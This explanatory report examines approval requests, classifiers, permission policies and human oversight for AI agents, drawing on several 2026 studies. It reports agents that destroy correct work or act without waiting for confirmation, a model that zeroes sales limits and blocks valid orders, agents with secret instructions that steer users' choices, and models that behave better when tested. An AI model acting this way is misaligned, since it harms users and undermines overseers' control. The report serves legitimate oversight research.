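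The classifier applies more than twenty rules for blocking actions. Some cover irreversible harm, such as deleting stored data in bulk or sending internal data to outsiders. Others cover weakening security, trusting unknown code, and bypassing a review or interfering with other people's work. The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to delete the versions of a project that colleagues share. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over the approvals.

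Anthropic measured both passes before it made auto mode the default.

| | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

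The second pass removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about 9 of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with artificial examples. The changes cut its miss rate on those examples from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so riskier work may have been more common in one group.

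All these figures come from the company that sells the product. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval but wants more independent confirmation that it resists attackers. Willison also points out that 11% of the dangerous commands got through. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

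### Rare and well-marked requests

The experiment tested whether people notice one bad request among many routine ones. No group of testers saw only a few requests, each with a clear warning, so the experiment can't show how well people would notice bad requests if an agent asked only about irreversible actions.

But fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may not have understood what the commands would do, and others may not have cared what happened to a test environment. Programmers protecting their own company's data might do better. Claude Code users do reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but they may dislike those plans rather than think them dangerous.

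Clearer approval requests probably help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the invoice totals. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and the mistake is visible only in the agent's earlier steps.

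| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The command, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be chance, but the overall fall is large. Even with the best version, nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions still got through. Half of all the requests were unsafe, which may have put the volunteers on their guard, whereas someone who sees one bad request a year may stop expecting any.

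*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action. A company could test this by planting a few dangerous requests among the rare ones its staff receive.

### Demanding evidence before a destructive action

An approval step can also require the agent to justify the action. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. In each of their 365 tasks, the agent inherits correct work or has just completed and checked it, and then a message or document wrongly blames that work for a fault. The agent can find evidence supporting the work but cannot get the fact that would settle the matter, so it should leave the work alone and ask for more information.

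In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for an error. The agent has no replacement certificate, and removing the existing one would switch off the site's encrypted connections. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol identified this problem and removed the certificate anyway. Across the 14 models that Mao and colleagues tested in Claude Code, the share of runs that damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

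They then tried three safeguards with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, running each model in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools. The first was a written instruction to find new, checkable evidence before undoing finished work. The second was a gate that blocked every destructive action until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The third was a gate that switched on only when the agent seemed to be accepting false blame or ignoring evidence.

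| Safeguard | Runs that damaged correct work | Runs in which the agent accepted false blame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 39.4% |
| Written instruction | 13.2% | 17.3% |
| Gate on every destructive action | 11.9% | 23.1% |
| Gate that switches on when needed | 10.8% | 18.5% |

The gate on every destructive action cut damage by about 72%, although agents still accepted false blame in nearly a quarter of runs. The written instruction did almost as well on average but was less dependable. With GPT-5.6-Sol in the Codex harness, damage fell from 49.9% of runs to 31.7% with the instruction and 16.7% with the gate. Across the eight combinations of model and harness, agents still did damage in 5% to 17% of runs with the gate in place.

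Every accusation in these tests was false, so the tests can't measure how often the gate would block a necessary correction. The follow-up messages were also fixed in advance, so the result is only weak evidence of how carefully a real user would give a second confirmation.

Some agents did damage with steps they treated as cautious. In one task, the model Hy3 identified that it needed confirmation before restoring some deleted files. It restored one without waiting, describing this as a "reversible stopgap", and caused partial damage. In another, GPT-5.6-Sol was uncertain whether a shop's stock figures were right, so it set the sales limits to zero as a precaution, which blocked most valid orders.

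### Ghanem's five criteria

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a rule for deciding how much autonomy each kind of action should get. It covers AI that writes, protects and tests software, and it uses five criteria:

- consequence, or how severe the harm would be
- reversibility, or whether and how quickly someone can undo the action
- time-criticality, or whether the decision must come faster than a competent person could review it
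- verifiability, or whether a check independent of the acting model exists
- adversarial exposure, or whether an attacker could influence the information behind the action

Ghanem calls reversibility the most important of these because it "converts an error into a cost".

| Most autonomy allowed | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The system acts, and people learn of it afterwards if at all | Easy to undo, minor, easy to verify and hard for attackers to influence |
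| The system acts within limits set in advance, while a person can stop it and later checks a sample | Urgent, and easy to undo or verify; or only one of the conditions above is missing |
| The system acts after a person approves the particular action | Serious or hard to undo, with time for a proper review |
| The system advises and a person acts | Hard to verify, and either serious or open to attackers |
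| People always decide | Changing the system's requirements or limits, accepting the remaining risk, replacing a model, or switching off a safeguard |

The rule avoids the main weakness of Canada's points system, but it leaves each organisation to decide what counts as "serious". It could also let an urgent action that is irreversible but easy to verify, such as wiping a stolen laptop, go ahead without individual approval. Elsewhere Ghanem says that actions allowed within preset limits should be reversible, which would rule out the wipe.

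Verifiability is the least familiar of the criteria. Ghanem measures it by how often errors escape both the system that acts and the one that checks it:

share of tasks with an uncaught error = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss errors on the same tasks where the agent makes them. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks, the agent errs 1% of the time and the checker misses 10% of the errors. On hard tasks, the figures are 9% and 50%. Multiplying the averages, 5% and 30%, suggests that 1.5% of tasks end with an uncaught error. The actual figure is 2.3%, because the errors and the misses both cluster in the hard tasks.

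This is a particular concern when a model checks another from the same family, as when Claude checks Claude. Ghanem therefore prefers checks that don't rely on a language model, such as a program that compares a payment's account number with a verified list.

Setting limits in advance saves people from approving each action, but the limits have to be good. Among the first 94 participants analysed in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), rules people wrote for themselves blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking them about each action. Even when asked, people still approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw. These results are a reason to have specialists write and test the limits.

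Ghanem also predicts that when there are many actions, checking a sample afterwards will catch more errors than asking someone to approve every one. Anthropic's results support the part about approval, because the testers caught less as they saw more prompts. Nobody has yet compared the two methods directly. Sampling happens too late to prevent irreversible harm, so it suits actions that people can still undo.

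### Whether a good record carries over

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends that agents earn autonomy over time, with developers using an agent's record to decide when to relax approval requirements. The organisations that use agents would choose between approval, live monitoring, reviews of many actions at once, and help from other AI systems.

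This works well for a task that the agent repeats. If an agent has made 1,000 file edits without a mistake, and the next edits are similar, its error rate is probably below 0.3%, because a higher rate would produce 1,000 correct edits in a row less than 5% of the time. But most of that record comes from actions that are easy to undo. If only 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's estimate, a clean record of 1,000 actions includes about eight irreversible ones. By the same calculation, eight successes rule out only error rates above about 31%.

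A good record on reversible tasks may also not carry over to irreversible ones, because the two can require different skills. An agent that edits product descriptions accurately may still misjudge what a customer is allowed to know when it sends an email. In tests by Mao and colleagues, agents often did a job correctly, checked it and then destroyed the result when someone blamed them. Ten of the 14 models did worse overall on work they had just completed than on work they had inherited. A record from one harness may not carry over to another either. Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 27% of runs in Claude Code and 43% in OpenCode.

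A better test would let the agent practise the irreversible action without carrying it out. For example, it could draft 300 emails for an employee to check before sending. If none contained a serious mistake, the rate of serious mistakes would probably be below 1%. That would support letting the agent send similar emails, but not letting it delete data. The company would need to repeat the test after changing the model. A model that detects it is being tested may also behave better than it would in ordinary work.

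### One agent's permissions

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers and update its product pages. The shop could start with these permissions.

| Action | Permission at first | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Allowed in the folders the agent needs | A new task that needs other folders |
| Editing files with backups | Allowed once software confirms that a backup exists | Checks of fewer edits if samples stay free of errors |
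| Refunding a customer | Allowed for small sums, up to a daily limit | A higher limit if audits find few wrong refunds |
| Emailing outsiders | An employee approves each email | Automatic sending of one kind of email after a trial with drafts |
| Deleting backups | Never allowed | Nothing in the agent's record |

Reading a file changes nothing, but an agent that has read customers' addresses can leak them. The shop should therefore give the agent access only to the files it needs, however reliable it has been.

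The shop can calculate which refunds are worth reviewing. Suppose 3% of refunds are wrong, the shop never gets that money back, and an employee's review costs €0.50 and catches half of the mistakes. The review pays for itself if the refund is more than about €33 (0.50 ÷ (0.03 × 0.5)). If the employee catches only 13.6% of mistakes, as testers did in Anthropic's experiment, that threshold rises to about €123. The daily limit matters too, because an attacker could otherwise persuade the agent to make hundreds of small refunds.

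A delivery update to the address on an order carries little risk, and software can check the address. But an employee of the shop should approve any email with an attachment or a new recipient, and the approval request should show what the attachment contains and where its contents came from.

Deleting backups would remove the reason for letting the agent edit files freely. The shop can have separate software delete old backups on a schedule that a manager sets, and give the agent no access to the software or the schedule. The agent also shouldn't be able to change its own permissions, because it could then remove any of these limits.

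### Decisions that companies might never delegate

Companies that develop AI face the same question about their own work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from Apollo Research, describes how these companies are handing research, the review of that research and eventually decisions to AI agents. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them.

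People still make the most consequential decisions. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of decisions they will never delegate to AI, such as whether to start a very large training run, deploy a new model internally, shut down an agent or weaken the monitoring of agents. Several of these would be hard to reverse. A badly aligned agent that approved its own successor could pass on its faults and weaken the checks that might have found them. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for some decisions but hasn't said which.

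A signature doesn't guarantee that a person made the decision. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. The report therefore proposes planting flawed proposals among the agents' real ones and measuring how many of the flawed ones reviewers reject. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind on people who review AI agents' work, but other fields already run similar tests. American airport security projects fake images of weapons onto its screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to analyse samples whose results the assessors already know.

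Someone who rejected every proposal would get a perfect score on the test, so companies should also report how many sound proposals people reject, as Hossain and colleagues did with safe actions. The results will be imprecise because such decisions are rare. If managers reject 8 of 10 flawed proposals, their true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

### Full autonomy or a human decision

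The case for full autonomy is strongest where recovery is quick and reliable. DARPA, an American defence research agency, banned human help in the final of its 2025 contest for AI systems. The systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software, and 18 real ones that nobody had known about. Ghanem argues that autonomy is justified for work like this, particularly when delay helps an attacker or when there are so many actions that approval would become a formality. An organisation could then spend less on approvals and more on backups, delays and independent checks.

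Better recovery can't make disclosed information secret again. Willison proposes keeping agents away from data and tools that could do serious harm, so that no one has to approve their use. That is safer than relying on an approver, but it rules out some useful work. For example, an agent needs access to customers' orders to answer questions about them.

There is a case for keeping some decisions human even if people catch no more errors than software. Ghanem gives people three roles: deciding what a system is for, answering for what it does, and being able to stop it if an attacker has compromised the automated checks. None of these requires a person to approve each action. A manager can answer for the shop's refund limit without seeing every refund, as long as they have the time, information and authority to change the limit.
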